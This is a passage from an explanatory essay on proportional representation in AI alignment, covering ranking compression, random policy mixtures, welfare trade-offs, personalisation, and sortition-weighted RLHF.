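Small sets of rankings are less fair when every ranking must count equally. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to represent n rankings by k equally weighted ones. Its axioms round each group's share down to a whole number of rankings, so a preference held by at least t · n/k annotators must appear in at least t of the k rankings. If the five annotators in the running example are reduced to two rankings, two copies of A, B, C satisfy all three axioms and leave the minority unrepresented. The axioms require a ranking that puts B first only when there are three rankings.

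A proof shows that a fast algorithm can always preserve how often each response appears near the top, and can always represent groups that agree on a set of top responses. Preserving every pairwise preference can be impossible, as in an example with four annotators, 24 responses and two output rankings. A computer search found no such failure with four annotators and up to seven responses.

### What a random mixture does for each user

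A proportional policy can represent a population well and still give individual users answers they dislike. Suppose the users have the same preferences as the annotators in the running example.

| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Always B | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A 60%, B 40% | 52% | 24% | 24% |

The mixture gives fewer users their favourite than always giving A would, and gives more users their last choice than always giving B would. The average utility of a mixture lies between the averages of its parts, so a developer who only wants to maximise average utility never needs a mixture. The arguments for proportionality are fairness between groups and stability, meaning that a shift in opinion from 51% to 49% barely changes the policy.

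Proportionality also ignores how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, a proportional chatbot would mention the grant one time in five and capture only a fifth of the possible gain in average utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that cases like this one make the worst-case welfare loss of random dictatorship unlimited. The loss was limited on four real datasets.

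One of those datasets contained 2,387 people's choices between chatbot responses. Random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and maximising average utility each left some of these people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The researchers suggest maximising average utility subject to a floor on each person's welfare, which removes the worst outcomes but leaves everyone else somewhat worse off.

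If a user's preferences are known, the system can choose the matching policy instead of drawing one at random. In the running example, every user would then get their first choice. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach because some users are in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. If 40% of people share such a user's taste on each, a proportional model that draws the three independently matches all of them only about 6% of the time. However, Halpern and colleagues note that personalised answers may reinforce what users already believe.

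An objective can also be proportional across questions. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies sequences of decisions in which each group has influence in proportion to its size. Applied to AI training, this might let a group with 40% of the annotators decide the training answer for about 40% of the prompts, and two users who asked the same question could still get the same answer.

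These methods represent groups only in proportion to their share of the people who supplied the data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing convenient pools of raters with panels chosen by lottery under demographic quotas, or reweighting existing raters to match such panels. Without a step like this, a calibrated set of reward models would reproduce the labelling team's biases.

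### Taste, fact and safety

As with maximal lotteries, random answers suit poems, colour schemes and jokes better than questions of fact. For creative requests like these, they also keep a model from repeating a few popular answers. But if contractors pick the better of two summaries 83% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, a proportional policy would produce the worse one 17% of the time. Proportional training treats every disagreement as a difference in values, so it preserves mistakes that voting would remove.

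A proportional policy gives dangerous preferences their share too. In the earlier vaccine example, the chatbot would endorse the conspiracy theory in one answer out of five. The researchers who proposed pairwise calibration accept that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's views. They add that answers that look neutral can hide a bias.

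It is less clear which rule suits political questions. Many users might accept an answer that sets out both sides, even if few would rank it first. Random dictatorship never gives this answer if it is nobody's favourite, and instead gives users partisan answers, some from one side and some from the other. Borda's rule would often choose the balanced answer. A developer who wants proportional variety in poems and a widely acceptable answer about abortion would need different rules for different prompts, and would first have to decide which rule applies to which prompts.
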